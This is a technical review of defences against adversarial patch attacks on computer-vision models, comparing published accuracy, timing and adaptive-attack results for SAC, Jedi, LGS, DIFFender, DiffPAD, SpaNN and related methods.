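The 5% row matches the paper's results for attacks adapted to each defence, so the other rows probably come from adaptive attacks too. DIFFender did best at every size, even though its prompts had been tuned only on 5% patches. But as patches grew from 5% to 15%, DIFFender's accuracy fell by 31.7 points, Jedi's by 33.8 and SAC's by 49.4.

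Jedi also did poorly on the smallest patches, and when they covered 0.5% of the image it did slightly worse than no defence. A patch of that size is 21 pixels wide in Inception-V3's usual 299 by 299 input, so it may barely raise the entropy of a larger window. Jedi also caused errors on 7.8% of clean images.

### What the patch hides

The decline with patch size has two possible causes. The defence may locate large patches less accurately, or the patch may cover so much of the object that the remaining pixels no longer show what it is, which better localisation can't fix.

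Suppose the mask is perfect and the pattern gives no clue to what lies beneath it. The defence then has only the visible pixels, v = (1 − A)·x. The best it can do is choose the most likely label given those pixels, so

accuracy ≤ average of max_y P(y | v)

where y is a label and the average runs over all the images. If 70% of photographs with the same visible pixels show a wolf and 30% show a husky, always answering "wolf" is right 70% of the time. A diffusion model might paint a very convincing wolf, but the painted pixels are a guess and add no evidence about this particular animal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for SAC when a patch hides a whole object. They note that a fainter patch may leave some of the original content, which a defence could try to recover.

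Researchers could separate the two causes by giving DIFFender the exact mask at every patch size and leaving its inpainting unchanged. Any remaining loss of accuracy would come from content hidden by the patch or from a poor fill, and any further loss with DIFFender's own masks would come from localisation. Wei and colleagues' ablations don't include this experiment.

In 2018, Hayes used Telea's inpainting with exact masks to undo 88.0% of untargeted LaVAN attacks on VGG-19 when patches covered 10% of the image. If that figure applied to DIFFender, hidden content and crude inpainting would explain only 12 of the 29.5 points it lost at that patch size. The comparison is loose because the classifier and attack differed, and the same repair worked less well against AdvP.

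In the table, DIFFender classified 56.6% of the images correctly with 15% patches, so at least that many could still be classified from what remained visible. If the patches covered similar parts of the images in each test, the loss of the hidden parts can explain at most 43.4 of the 65.2 points that SAC lost. The other 21.8 points must come from SAC's masks or its black fill. The masks are the more likely cause, because with 5% patches, inpainting raised DIFFender's accuracy by only 4.3 points over leaving the masked area blank, although inpainting may matter more for larger holes.

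Retuning DIFFender's prompts on patches covering 15% of the image would be an easier test. Tuning mainly improves its masks, so if accuracy recovered, most of the recovered portion would have been lost because DIFFender located the patches poorly.

Tests of other defences have covered a narrower range of patch sizes. Under adaptive attack on COCO, SAC's mAP was 43.6% for patches 75 pixels wide, 44.0% for 100 pixels and 39.2% for 125 pixels, compared with 49.0% on clean images. Its U-Net was trained on patches 100 pixels wide. DiffPAD located patches of 3%, 5% and 7% about equally accurately, but Fu and colleagues didn't test larger ones. They argue that a very large patch would make the image unrecognisable to people too.

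### Clothes as a very large patch

That argument doesn't apply to clothing, because people easily recognise a person in a patterned shirt. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, after testing how patch size affects Feature Norm Clip (FNC). FNC limits the strength of signals inside the detector rather than purifying the image.

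They set the patch's side to 0.2 times the diagonal of the box around each person, then enlarged it to up to 1.5 times that length. For a person whose box is 100 by 240 pixels, the diagonal is 260, so the side grows from 52 to 78 pixels and the patch's share of the box rises from 11% to 25%. The pattern always had 300 by 300 adjustable pixels, so a larger patch didn't give the attacker more values to optimise.

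With patches at their original size, Faster R-CNN with FNC had an average precision above 53% for every type of patch tested, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. At 1.5 times that size, patches adapted to FNC eliminated its advantage, but patches not adapted to it still left average precision above 60%. Enlarging the patch therefore defeated FNC in this test only when the attacker also adapted the patch, although the paper says that enlargement alone can defeat a defence.

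To make the clothes, Zhang and colleagues optimised a texture on a 3D model of a person, using several defended detectors at once. They printed it on cloth, had a shirt and trousers made, and filmed two people turning around in them. They counted the attack as successful in a frame if the detector drew no sufficiently accurate box around the person with confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded in 96.06% of frames without a defence and in over 64.84% with each of nine defences, including LGS, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard.

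Even a perfect mask might not help when the adversarial pattern covers a person's clothes. Masking all of the clothes would leave little more than the head, hands and feet visible. An inpainting model could then fill the gap with background, which would hide the person as the attacker intended.

### Several patches and irregular shapes

DiffPAD's single square window can't cover patches that are far apart. If an image has two 40-by-40-pixel patches on opposite sides, their total area is 3,200 pixels, so DiffPAD looks for one square about 57 pixels wide. That window can cover all of one patch and some clean background, but the other patch reaches the classifier unchanged.

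Long, thin patches cause a similar problem. A 20-by-120-pixel strip has the same area as a square 49 pixels wide, but that square can cover only 41% of the strip. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give adversarial eyeglasses as an example.

SAC's U-Net can mark any number of regions, but its shape completion is designed for one square. If the U-Net perfectly marks two separate patches of side s, a window placed on one patch differs from the mask at all s² pixels of the other. Divided by s², this distance is 1, which is above every tolerance SAC uses. Only a window that includes parts of both patches could have a smaller distance. Shape completion therefore adds nothing to the mask, and any patch pixels the U-Net misses stay in the image.

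Two patches close together have the opposite effect. If two patches 50 pixels wide are 25 pixels apart, the first windows to pass with SAC's COCO settings are 125 pixels wide and contain both patches. Together, these windows cover about 25,000 pixels, five times the combined area of the patches. Liu and colleagues used one patch per image, so they didn't test either case.

"Segment and Complete" (SAC) tested single patches of other shapes, including circles, triangles and ellipses, with about the same number of pixels as the squares. SAC remained effective under adaptive attack, although its masks could be larger than the patches.

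Some defences discard small detected regions to avoid false alarms, which gives attackers a reason to split a patch. A defence that ignores regions under 400 pixels will flag one patch of 30 by 30 pixels but miss nine separate patches of 10 by 10 pixels with the same total area. Digital Watermarking sets a minimum area, and Jedi discards scattered fragments.

Some defences cover parts of the image in turn. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that one of these, PatchCleanser, needs to know the patch's size in advance. Multiple patches also increase the number of mask combinations to try. If one mask has 36 possible positions, two masks have 630 possible pairs.

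DIFFender's mask can have any number of parts and any shape. Wei and colleagues show DIFFender removing several irregular patches from infrared images, but they didn't measure how its accuracy changes with the number of patches.

### Detecting an unknown number of patches

*SpaNN* is the most detailed test of multiple patches, but its method, also called SpaNN, only detects attacks and doesn't repair the image. The method takes the output of an early convolutional layer of the protected model and adds up the channels to get one sum at each position. It then marks every position whose sum is at least β times the largest sum in the image, for 20 values of β from 0 to 0.95.

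At each threshold, SpaNN uses a clustering algorithm to group neighbouring marked positions. It then records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural network classifies the image from the resulting four curves, each with 20 points.

The curves contain information that a single threshold would lose. If most of an image produces values around 4 and the largest is 10, the ordinary positions stay marked until β passes 0.4. If a patch raises the largest value to 20, those positions stay marked only until β passes 0.2. This earlier drop can occur with one patch or several, which may be why SpaNN works on multiple patches after training only on single ones.

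The next table shows how accurately SpaNN and three other methods distinguished clean ImageNet images from successfully attacked ones. Guessing would score about 50%. Themis looks for dense areas of strong signals and covers them one at a time. It raises an alarm if the prediction changes, as Jedi does in this test.

| Method | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
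| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |

Themis had the best score with one patch but was close to guessing with four. It assumes at most one patch, so when it covers one of several, the others can still cause the wrong label. NAPGuard improved with more patches because it searches for them directly and had more chances to find one. Jedi's score fell from 90.2% with one patch to 62.0% with four on CIFAR-10, and fell less on ImageNet.

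On INRIA, the attack used either one patch covering 20% of each person's bounding box or two covering 10% each. From one patch to two, SpaNN's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 95.1%, while Jedi's fell from 68.9% to 62.3%. Themis improved here, from 87.9% to 92.6%. These figures are less precise than those for ImageNet because the single patch succeeded on only about 66 of the 288 test images.

SpaNN needs separate training for each dataset and protected model. The SpaNN paper suggests that the clusters might also help to locate and repair patches, but leaves this to future work.

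### Real stickers

The next table gives Wei and colleagues' results for RHDE, the attack with ordinary stickers, which ignored the defences.

| Defence | ImageNet, Inception-V3 | ImageNet, Swin-S | Faces, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 51.6% | 42.8% |
| SAC | 41.0% | 54.9% | 43.2% |
| Jedi | 47.7% | 67.6% | 43.9% |
| LGS | 49.6% | 69.1% | 53.5% |
| DIFFender | 53.5% | 70.3% | 60.7% |

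DIFFender had the highest accuracy in all three tests but recovered only 23% to 39% of the accuracy lost to the stickers. With DIFFender, Inception-V3 mislabelled 46.5% of the images with stickers and 11.7% of those with AdvP patches, even though AdvP is a much stronger attack when there is no defence. SAC corrected only about six of the 512 images for Inception-V3. LGS came within 1.2 percentage points of DIFFender on Swin-S, but it reduced accuracy on clean faces to 60.9%.

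Jedi searches for high entropy, but a sticker can have low entropy because the attacker optimises its placement, not its pattern. A cartoon printed in four equally common shades has an entropy of 2 bits out of a possible 8, so nearby grass or fur could easily score higher. LGS darkens areas of sharp contrast, which large areas of flat colour have only at their outlines. SAC's U-Net was trained on optimised patterns, which look very different from a cartoon.

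DIFFender's comparison of restorations may also work less well on stickers, because a diffusion model has probably seen many cartoons and can restore them consistently. An odd position may still reveal a sticker, though. On Inception-V3, DIFFender reached 47.0% with empty prompts and 53.5% after tuning on AdvP patches. Wei and colleagues expect tuning on natural-looking patches to help further.

Part of the remaining loss may be impossible to recover. RHDE searches for the most damaging position, which may be over the feature that identifies the object or face. Removing the sticker then leaves a hole in the part of the image most useful to the classifier. Putting a plain grey shape in the same position would show how much of the damage comes from covering the object.

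### Natural-looking patches in recent tests

The main attack in *SpaNN*'s INRIA tests was a natural-looking patch generated by a diffusion model, which was not in SpaNN's training data. The paper also compares SpaNN with NAPGuard on two groups of unfamiliar patches. NAPGuard did clearly worse on the harder group, while SpaNN's results hardly changed. The two groups contained only 22 and 16 clean images, so the comparison provides little evidence about false alarms.

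NAPGuard is built on the assumption that even natural-looking patches contain distinctive fine detail, so it filters out smoother features before searching for them. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that these patches are hard to detect mainly because they differ from those in the training data. Training existing defences on the team's more varied collection, which includes circles, dogs and cartoon patterns, raised their average precision by a mean of 15.09 points. This is encouraging for trained defences, but a method with a fixed rule, such as LGS, can't learn from new examples.

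Their benchmark also shows that defenses with similar mean scores can have different worst cases. PAD and NutNet had almost the same mean, but PAD's lowest score for any combination of detector and attack was 41.0%, while NutNet's was 55.8%. SAC's lowest score was 20.6%.

DIFFender did much worse on this benchmark than in Wei and colleagues' tests on classifiers. It averaged 56.2%, below LGS and Jedi, and its lowest score was 12.0%. With the detector YOLOv7, it scored 56.5%, compared with 65.1% for no defence. The benchmark mixes noise-like and natural-looking patches, so these figures don't show which kind caused the failures. The patches were also on the people the detector had to find, and repainting part of a person may make that person harder to detect.

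*Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) avoids assumptions about patch shape by comparing parts of an image with a stored collection of square, round, triangular and realistic patches. The method compares features, so a patch with an unusual outline can still match, but only if it is similar enough to something in the collection to pass a threshold. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still lists unfamiliar patches as a weakness of existing defences.

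## How long does purification take, and when must it run?

A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. To keep up on a single processor, the purifier and vision model must together finish within that time. If the vision model takes 20 milliseconds, the purifier has 13 left.

If each frame took 0.27 seconds, nine processors taking turns could keep up with the camera, but every prediction would still arrive 0.27 seconds late. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 7.5 metres in that time. The same delay hardly matters for a door lock that checks one face at a time.

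### Measured times

Fu and colleagues timed four purifiers on 256-by-256-pixel images, in a project that used Nvidia A100 graphics processors. The last two columns of the table convert those times into frames and distance.

| Purifier | Time per image | Frames arriving meanwhile | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.27 s | 8 | 7.5 m |
| Jedi | 0.32 s | 10 | 9 m |
| DiffPAD | 2.45 s | 74 | 68 m |
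| DiffPure | 8.59 s | 258 | 239 m |

None of the four comes close to 33 milliseconds. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPAD is slower than SAC and Jedi and that its running time limits real-time use. DiffPAD takes about nine times as long as SAC, and in their tests on ConvNeXt it was 2.5 points more accurate than SAC under AdvP.

Timings vary a lot between set-ups. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which detects attacks by adding its own defensive patches to the image, compares its speed with that of several other defences. LGS and SAC each took less than about 0.1 seconds in its tests, so SAC ran at least twice as fast as in Fu and colleagues' test. But 0.1 seconds is three frames, so this upper limit doesn't show whether either defence fits the budget. LGS needs only simple arithmetic on each pixel and its neighbours. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer and colleagues ran it on all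 50,000 ImageNet validation images using a quad-core desktop computer.

PAD is by far the slowest of the patch defences with a published time. Zheng and colleagues measured 30 seconds per image, in which time a camera running at 30 frames per second captures 900 frames. Almost all of this time must go into finding the patch, because PAD then paints it black, a fill that Jing and colleagues chose partly for its speed. Some of the time is probably avoidable, since Zhu and colleagues used a faster version of PAD in their robot tests.

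Slower defences don't necessarily protect better. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, SAC was the fastest. NutNet was also among the fastest, probably because its network is so small, and it protected slightly better than PAD. AntiStyler processes 10 to 12 images per second, or roughly one image for every three frames of video.

Fu et al.'s timings don't include PatchZero, which is probably slower than SAC because its network has about 25 times as many parameters. They also don't include DIFFender, whose code was not public at the time. Kang et al. and Wei et al. report DIFFender's running time in diffusion steps rather than seconds.

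### Running the slow part only when needed

A diffusion purifier spends most of its time running its noise predictor repeatedly, and each run is called a network evaluation. DIFFender needs only six evaluations to locate the patch, one for each estimate in its three pairs of one-step estimates. It compares the estimates in compressed form, so it doesn't have to decode them into pixels.

Repainting the patch takes the full sequence. Wei and colleagues suggest running it only when DIFFender has detected a patch, since attacks should affect only a small fraction of images. If repainting takes 50 evaluations, a typical setting for Stable Diffusion, and DIFFender flags a share p of the images, the average per image is

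6 + 50·p

By this count, DIFFender uses 6.5 evaluations if it flags 1% of images and 56 if it flags all of them. DiffPure uses 150 at a noise ratio of 0.15 if it runs every step. The claim that DIFFender is "several times more efficient" than DiffPure is therefore plausible, but the comparison is rough because the two defences use different diffusion models, and one evaluation may take longer in one than in the other.

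The 1% figure is right only if DIFFender flags almost no clean images, and Wei and colleagues' results contradict this. With a blank fill, Inception-V3 mislabelled 13.7% of clean images. A blank fill changes only masked pixels, so DIFFender must have masked part of at least 13.7% of the clean images. If every non-empty mask triggers repainting, the average rises to at least 12.9 evaluations, twice the average at 1%. It could be much higher, because many false masks cover unimportant background and cause no error, so the 13.7% doesn't include them. A defender could ignore small masks to save time, but this would let small patches through.

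An average is also the wrong measure for video, because a patch normally stays in view for many frames in a row. If a system could run ten evaluations between two frames, which is optimistic for current diffusion models, it could handle an average of 6.5. But if a car passes a sticker that stays in view for three seconds, or 90 frames, repairing them all takes 5,040 evaluations. The system can run only 900 in that time, enough for 16 frames, so the other 74 have to wait. Once the sticker is out of view, each new clean frame uses six evaluations and leaves four for the backlog, so catching up takes about 35 seconds. The system could drop the waiting frames, but then it would miss 82% of the frames that show the patch.

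An attacker can exploit this without fooling the vision model, because the patch only has to trigger the localiser, as an ordinary, badly hidden patch does. A busy poster that sets off false alarms would have the same effect by accident. A system that must respond on time therefore has to be fast enough to repair every frame, and skipping repair on clean frames only reduces its energy use or frees the processor for other work.

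A system could avoid the slow path by filling the patch with a plain colour whenever time is short. DIFFender would then need six evaluations for every frame, attacked or not. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the blank fill lowered accuracy by at most 5.5 points, a small loss compared with dropping most of the frames. A system could also run the vision model on the original frame while the localiser is working, and run it again only if the localiser finds a patch. This would shorten the delay on clean frames but not on attacked ones.

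*Fight Fire with Fire* also saves time by skipping both of its checks, canary and woodpecker, on the many clean images in which it finds no suspicious area. The canary check catches most attacked images, so few of them need the woodpecker check. Using both checks therefore takes less than twice as long as using one, and the method handles about ten frames a second. It runs at most two checks, whereas DIFFender's slow path takes more than nine times as many evaluations as its fast one.

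### Four rounds or two?

Fu and colleagues argue that DiffPAD needs less computation than DIFFender because it generates an image only twice, once to find the patch and once to repaint it. They say DIFFender must do so at least four times, apparently three times to find the patch and once to repaint it.

This count treats all rounds as equal, but each of DIFFender's three localisation rounds takes two evaluations, while each of DiffPAD's rounds takes 20. The table compares the two methods, again assuming that DIFFender needs 50 evaluations for repainting.

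| | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the patch | 6 | 20 |
| Repainting it | 50 | 20 |
| Total, image judged clean | 6 | 20 |
| Total, image judged attacked | 56 | 40 |

DiffPAD's total for clean images assumes that it stops when the restoration error is below its limit of 62. It then needs fewer evaluations than DIFFender for an attacked image and more for a clean one. If both defences flag the same share of images, their averages are equal when

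6 + 50·p = 20 + 20·p

so p is about 0.47. DIFFender needs fewer evaluations on average unless the defences flag almost half of all images. For a system that has to cope with an attack on every frame, DiffPAD's 40 is the better figure.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that DIFFender needs 50 evaluations to repaint. If it could repaint in 20, as DiffPAD does, it would need only 26 evaluations for an attacked image and would take less compute in every case. Kang and colleagues suggest faster sampling methods as a next step.

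The number of network evaluations also doesn't determine which defence is faster. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, so each evaluation takes less computation than it would on pixels, which DiffPAD's model uses. But Stable Diffusion's network is large, and it has to compress the image first. Comparing their speed would require running both defences on the same processor and the same images, with the same proportion of them attacked.

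### Fewer diffusion steps

The obvious way to speed up a diffusion purifier is to take fewer, longer steps. DiffPAD already does this, using 20 steps per round with a type of model that normally takes hundreds. It runs 40 evaluations in 2.45 seconds, or about 61 milliseconds per evaluation, including the rest of its processing.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster purifier built around a newer kind of diffusion model that can restore an image in a few dozen steps. The paper compares it with DiffPure and with a 2023 defence by Lee and Kim that can purify an image up to eight times in succession. All times are for 256×256-pixel ImageNet images on one Nvidia H100, a newer processor than the A100.

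| Purifier | Diffusion steps | Time per image | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, eight runs | 620 | 46.98 s | 76 ms |
| Lee and Kim, one run | 200 | 15.88 s | 79 ms |
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 s | 41 ms |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 s | 37 ms |

NADD's headline claim is a 47-fold speed-up over Lee and Kim's defence, though the times in the table give a factor of 43.5. NADD is also 3.8 times as fast as DiffPure, almost entirely because it takes fewer steps, since each step takes almost as long. DiffPure ran about twice as fast in NADD's tests as in Fu and colleagues' test, so times from the two papers can't be compared directly.

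Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD only against faint noise spread over the whole image, not against patches. When the noise changed each pixel by up to 4/255, NADD's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 44.2%, compared with 38.7% for DiffPure.

NADD would probably not work as well on patches. It adds much more noise than DiffPure, so to preserve the scene it pulls the restored image towards a random point near the input during the early, noisiest steps of the restoration. When Nguyen and colleagues continued this pull to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the model rebuilt the attacker's noise. A patch is far easier to rebuild than faint noise because its large shapes and strong contrasts are part of the image that NADD steers towards. The fast diffusion model could still be useful in a defence that first masks the patch and then repaints only the masked area.

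The next step would be to restore the image in a single evaluation. Engineers can train a network to turn a noisy image into a clean one in one step, often by distillation, which means training it to imitate a slower diffusion model. Nguyen and colleagues list consistency models, one such type of network, as future work. In principle, such a model could replace DIFFender's 50 repainting evaluations with one or a few, and the slow path would then take little longer than the fast one.

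Even a single step might be too slow for video. At NADD's speed, one step takes 37 milliseconds on an H100, and video at 30 frames a second allows only 33 milliseconds per frame. Some sampling methods run the network twice in each step. If NADD's does, one evaluation takes about 19 milliseconds, which leaves 14 for the vision model and everything else. A purifier in a car would probably also have to run on a weaker processor than an H100. Reaching 30 frames a second with a diffusion model therefore requires a smaller network as well as fewer steps.

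## Does purification survive an attacker who optimises through it?

The classical defences did not survive attackers who optimised through them. Trained localisers and diffusion purifiers have done much better in adaptive tests, but their designers ran most of those tests, and some used attacks that look too weak to show whether the defences are robust.

### Smoothing and watermarking

The first thorough test came from Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They attacked Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) and Hayes's Digital Watermarking on the classifiers from the original papers, Inception-V3 and VGG19. They first used a gradient attack that ignored the defence, and the classifiers' accuracy stayed close to the published figures. They then repeated the attack with the defence included in the gradient calculation. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet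 for three patch widths.

| Defence | Attacker | 42 pixels | 52 pixels | 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | accounts for it | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | accounts for it | 13% | 8% | 5% |

These attackers succeeded even though they could only put patches in the corners of the image, where a patch seldom hides the main object.

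Against Digital Watermarking, Chiang and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in. LGS was even easier to attack. Its yes-or-no test for each block has no useful gradient, but its darkening step does, and that was enough for the attack. Naseer and colleagues had tested LGS against BPDA themselves and reported that it withstood it, but outside researchers with a better attack later cut its accuracy to 3%.

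Accuracy under attack is only ever an upper limit. A defence's true robust accuracy is its accuracy against the worst patch that the rules allow, so

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack that someone has tried

Testing a classifier with an attack gives only an upper limit on its accuracy against patches, because a better attack could lower the result. Chiang and colleagues responded by training classifiers for which they could compute a lower limit. They treat each pixel in the patch as an unknown value between 0 and 1 and work out, layer by layer, the range that every value in the network could take. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies under the patch and b is a visible pixel with the value 0.5, its output must lie between −1.5 and 0.5. An image counts as certified if, wherever the patch is, the lowest possible score for the right label is higher than the highest possible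 score for every other label.

Such a guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. None of the purifiers described here has one for its whole pipeline. SAC's shape completion comes closest, but its guarantee holds only if the U-Net makes few errors, and an adaptive attacker tries to cause those errors.

### Optical flow

Scheurer and colleagues extended the test to motion estimation, where LGS and Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) had only been evaluated against attackers who did not account for them. They designed attacks against both defences for seven optical-flow networks, using patches 100 pixels wide. The attacks replaced the steps without usable gradients and penalised sharp contrast inside the patch to make it harder to detect. For each network, the researchers tried several optimisation settings and kept the most damaging one.

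Their score is how far, in pixels, the patch shifts the estimated flow on average, excluding the area of the patch itself. Lower scores are better. The table shows scores for four of the networks on KITTI driving footage.

| Network | No defence, ordinary patch | LGS, ordinary patch | LGS, adapted patch | ILP, ordinary patch | ILP, adapted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
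| SpyNet | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.51 |

Adapted patches undid much of the protection the defences gave FlowNetC. With ILP, the adapted patch had three quarters of the effect that an ordinary patch had on the undefended network.

On the more accurate networks, adapting the patch made little difference because the defences themselves were already doing the harm. Several of the adapted patches for these networks came out noisy, even though the attack penalised contrast. Scheurer and colleagues traced this to the way LGS and ILP erase detail throughout clean frames. When a frame contains a very noisy patch, the defences mainly erase the patch, probably because both measure contrast relative to the strongest contrast in the frame. The rest of the picture then keeps its detail, which changes the flow there.

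They tested this explanation with a plain, hand-designed checkerboard. It shifted RAFT's flow by only 0.19 pixels without a defence, but by 1.45 with LGS and 1.53 with ILP. So the attacker hardly needs to fool the flow network.

The score overstates the harm because it counts every change in the flow as damage, including in areas where the flow became more accurate when the patch appeared. Still, a car has a problem if its motion estimates jump whenever a checkerboard comes into view, even if some of the jumps make the estimates more accurate.

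### PatchZero and SAC

Trained localisers have an initial advantage because their designers can include adaptive attacks in the training, as PatchZero's second stage does. Xu and colleagues tested the resulting network against attackers who ignored it and those who optimised through it. AutoPGD in the table is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Task and attack | No defence | Attacker ignores PatchZero | Attacker accounts for it |
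|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, masked PGD | 14.4% | 75.6% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet, masked AutoPGD | 9.4% | 76.8% | 70.0% |
| RESISC-45, masked PGD | 3.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| RESISC-45, masked AutoPGD | 1.7% | 85.0% | 76.4% |
| Pascal VOC, masked PGD (average precision) | 6.5% | 41.5% | 35.1% |

PatchZero's worst result is on ImageNet, where it lost 20 points when the attack accounted for the defence. The milder AutoPGD result there is less reassuring because that attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while masked PGD had no such limit. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger loss on ImageNet to its greater variety of images.

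On RESISC-45, the attacker also needed few undetected pixels to lower accuracy. Under AutoPGD, PatchZero's network found 99.8% of the patch pixels when the attacker ignored the network and 98.8% when the attacker optimised against it. Accuracy was 8.6 points lower in the second case. If the network had found each patch either completely or not at all, it would have missed about one more patch in a hundred, which could have lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Most of the extra errors must therefore have come from patches that it found almost entirely. A patch in these images covers about 5,900 pixels, so the 1.2% that the network missed averages about 70 pixels per patch.

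SAC lost much less in its designers' tests. Liu and colleagues attacked detectors with patches 100 pixels wide and measured mAP.

| Defence | COCO, attacker ignores it | COCO, attacker accounts for it | xView, attacker ignores it | xView, attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 14.4% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| JPEG compression | 37.2% | 18.0% | 15.9% | 8.3% |
| LGS | 35.2% | 15.9% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
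| SAC | 45.0% | 44.0% | 23.2% | 22.1% |

LGS scored within about a point of having no defence. SAC's score barely changed, but the test favoured it because every square patch had a side length already on the list SAC uses for shape completion. On xView, shape completion added 6.7 points under adaptive attack, so squares of other sizes might have done more damage there.

SAC's testers used a straight-through estimator at the threshold. Xu and colleagues believe this is a weaker stand-in for the threshold than the sigmoid they used against PatchZero, but they never compared the two because they had no access to SAC's code.

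It isn't obvious that they are right. A sigmoid is steep near the threshold and nearly flat far from it, so it gives the attacker a strong signal about borderline pixels and almost none about pixels that the network confidently assigns to the patch. The straight-through estimator gives the same weight to both. Liu and colleagues did try alternatives elsewhere in the pipeline. In one, they also passed gradients through SAC's search for a tolerance, which weakened the attack in nearly all the settings they checked on 200 images.

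The objection also applies to PatchZero. It reports adaptive results only for the sigmoid, the same stand-in used in training, and a network trained to resist one kind of gradient may not resist others.

### Nine conditions on the same classifier

The closest thing to a shared test is the adaptive comparison in the DIFFender paper, where Kang and colleagues attacked several defences on Inception-V3 and Swin-S. Fu and colleagues later ran DiffPAD on Inception-V3 and compared its scores with figures copied from that paper. Accuracy without an attack or a defence is 100%.

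| Defence | Inception-V3, AdvP | Inception-V3, LaVAN | Swin-S, AdvP | Swin-S, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.2% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| JPEG compression | 0.4% | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Digital Watermarking | 1.2% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| DiffPure | 10.5% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 26.2% |
| LGS | 55.5% | 50.4% | 65.6% | 59.8% |
| Jedi | 67.6% | 20.3% | 89.1% | 12.1% |
| SAC | 84.2% | 65.2% | 92.8% | 84.6% |
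| DIFFender | 88.3% | 71.9% | 94.5% | 85.9% |
| DiffPAD | 90.0% | 88.3% | – | – |

Jedi's results show the risk of testing a defence against a single attack. On Swin-S, Jedi came within about five points of DIFFender under AdvP but dropped to 12.1% under LaVAN. Kang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder Jedi uses to complete its masks had learned one style of patch and didn't generalise.

JPEG compression and DiffPure did much better in DiffPAD's main tests than they do here. In those tests, Fu and colleagues attacked ConvNeXt without accounting for the defence, and both methods kept accuracy between 73.9% and 74.9%. The adaptive attacker may not explain the whole collapse, because the classifiers also differ, and that matters a lot. When Naseer and colleagues tested JPEG compression on Inception-V3 years earlier, against LaVAN patches covering 4% of the image, accuracy was only 22.0%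 even though the attackers ignored the compression.

The COCO results give a cleaner estimate because the detector and the patch size stay the same. JPEG compression raised mAP by 22.8 points when the attacker ignored it but by only 3.6 points when the attacker accounted for it, so the adaptive attack removed about 84% of the benefit.

### How hard did the attackers try?

LGS provides a check on the strength of the attacks in this comparison, because Chiang's group had already broken it on the same classifier. Their patches, 60 pixels wide, reduced its accuracy to 3%. Kang and colleagues used patches covering 5% of the image, or about 67 pixels wide at Inception-V3's usual input size. These larger patches should have done at least as much damage, but LGS still scored 55.5% and 50.4%.

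Some of the gap arises because Kang's group used only images that the classifier already labelled correctly, but that can't explain the difference between 3% and 50%. The two groups may have configured LGS differently, but the simplest explanation is that the attack in the DIFFender comparison was much weaker than it could have been. If it missed half of the images on which LGS can fail, it may also have missed many on which SAC, Jedi or DIFFender can fail.

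One possible cause is that Kang's group attacked the older defences with BPDA, which treated each defence's output as equal to its input when computing gradients, while Chiang and colleagues passed gradients through the smoothing itself. But Liu's group used the same approximation for LGS, and their attack still removed nearly all of its benefit, so the approximation probably isn't the only cause. Their attack ran for 200 steps, compared with 100 in the DIFFender comparison.

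The number of steps is a more serious problem for DiffPAD. Fu and colleagues ran AdvP and LaVAN for 500 iterations when the attacker ignored the defence, but only 100 when the attacker accounted for it. The adaptive attacker has the harder search, because the patch must get past the purifier and fool the classifier.

DiffPAD's stand-in was also the less informative one. Fu and colleagues describe it as assuming that the purifier's output equals the clean image. Taken literally, this would give the attacker no gradient, because the clean image doesn't depend on the patch. Presumably they used the usual method, passing the classifier's gradient back to the patch as though the purifier had left the image unchanged.

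Either way, the gradient contains nothing about how DiffPAD finds the patch, so the attack doesn't optimise for evading detection. It can still produce a patch that DiffPAD misses, but only by chance.

Kang and colleagues' attack on DIFFender did account for the threshold, so DiffPAD's lead under LaVAN, 88.3% to 71.9%, is hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues think DiffPAD's more exact localisation explains the lead, and it might, but a weaker attack on DiffPAD would produce the same result. Fu and colleagues also sampled their own 512 images, and DiffPAD already scored 2.7 points higher than DIFFender on images without a patch.

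Sampling error is a smaller issue. With n images and a measured accuracy p, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96·√(p·(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error for DIFFender's 88.3% on 512 images is 2.8 points, which gives a range of 85.5% to 91.1%. DiffPAD's 90.0% under AdvP falls within that range, so the difference doesn't show which defence is better. The 16.4-point gap under LaVAN is far too large to be due to chance. But the margin only covers how the result might vary with other images under the same attack, and a better attack could reduce it to well below 85.5%.

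### Does randomness protect a diffusion purifier?

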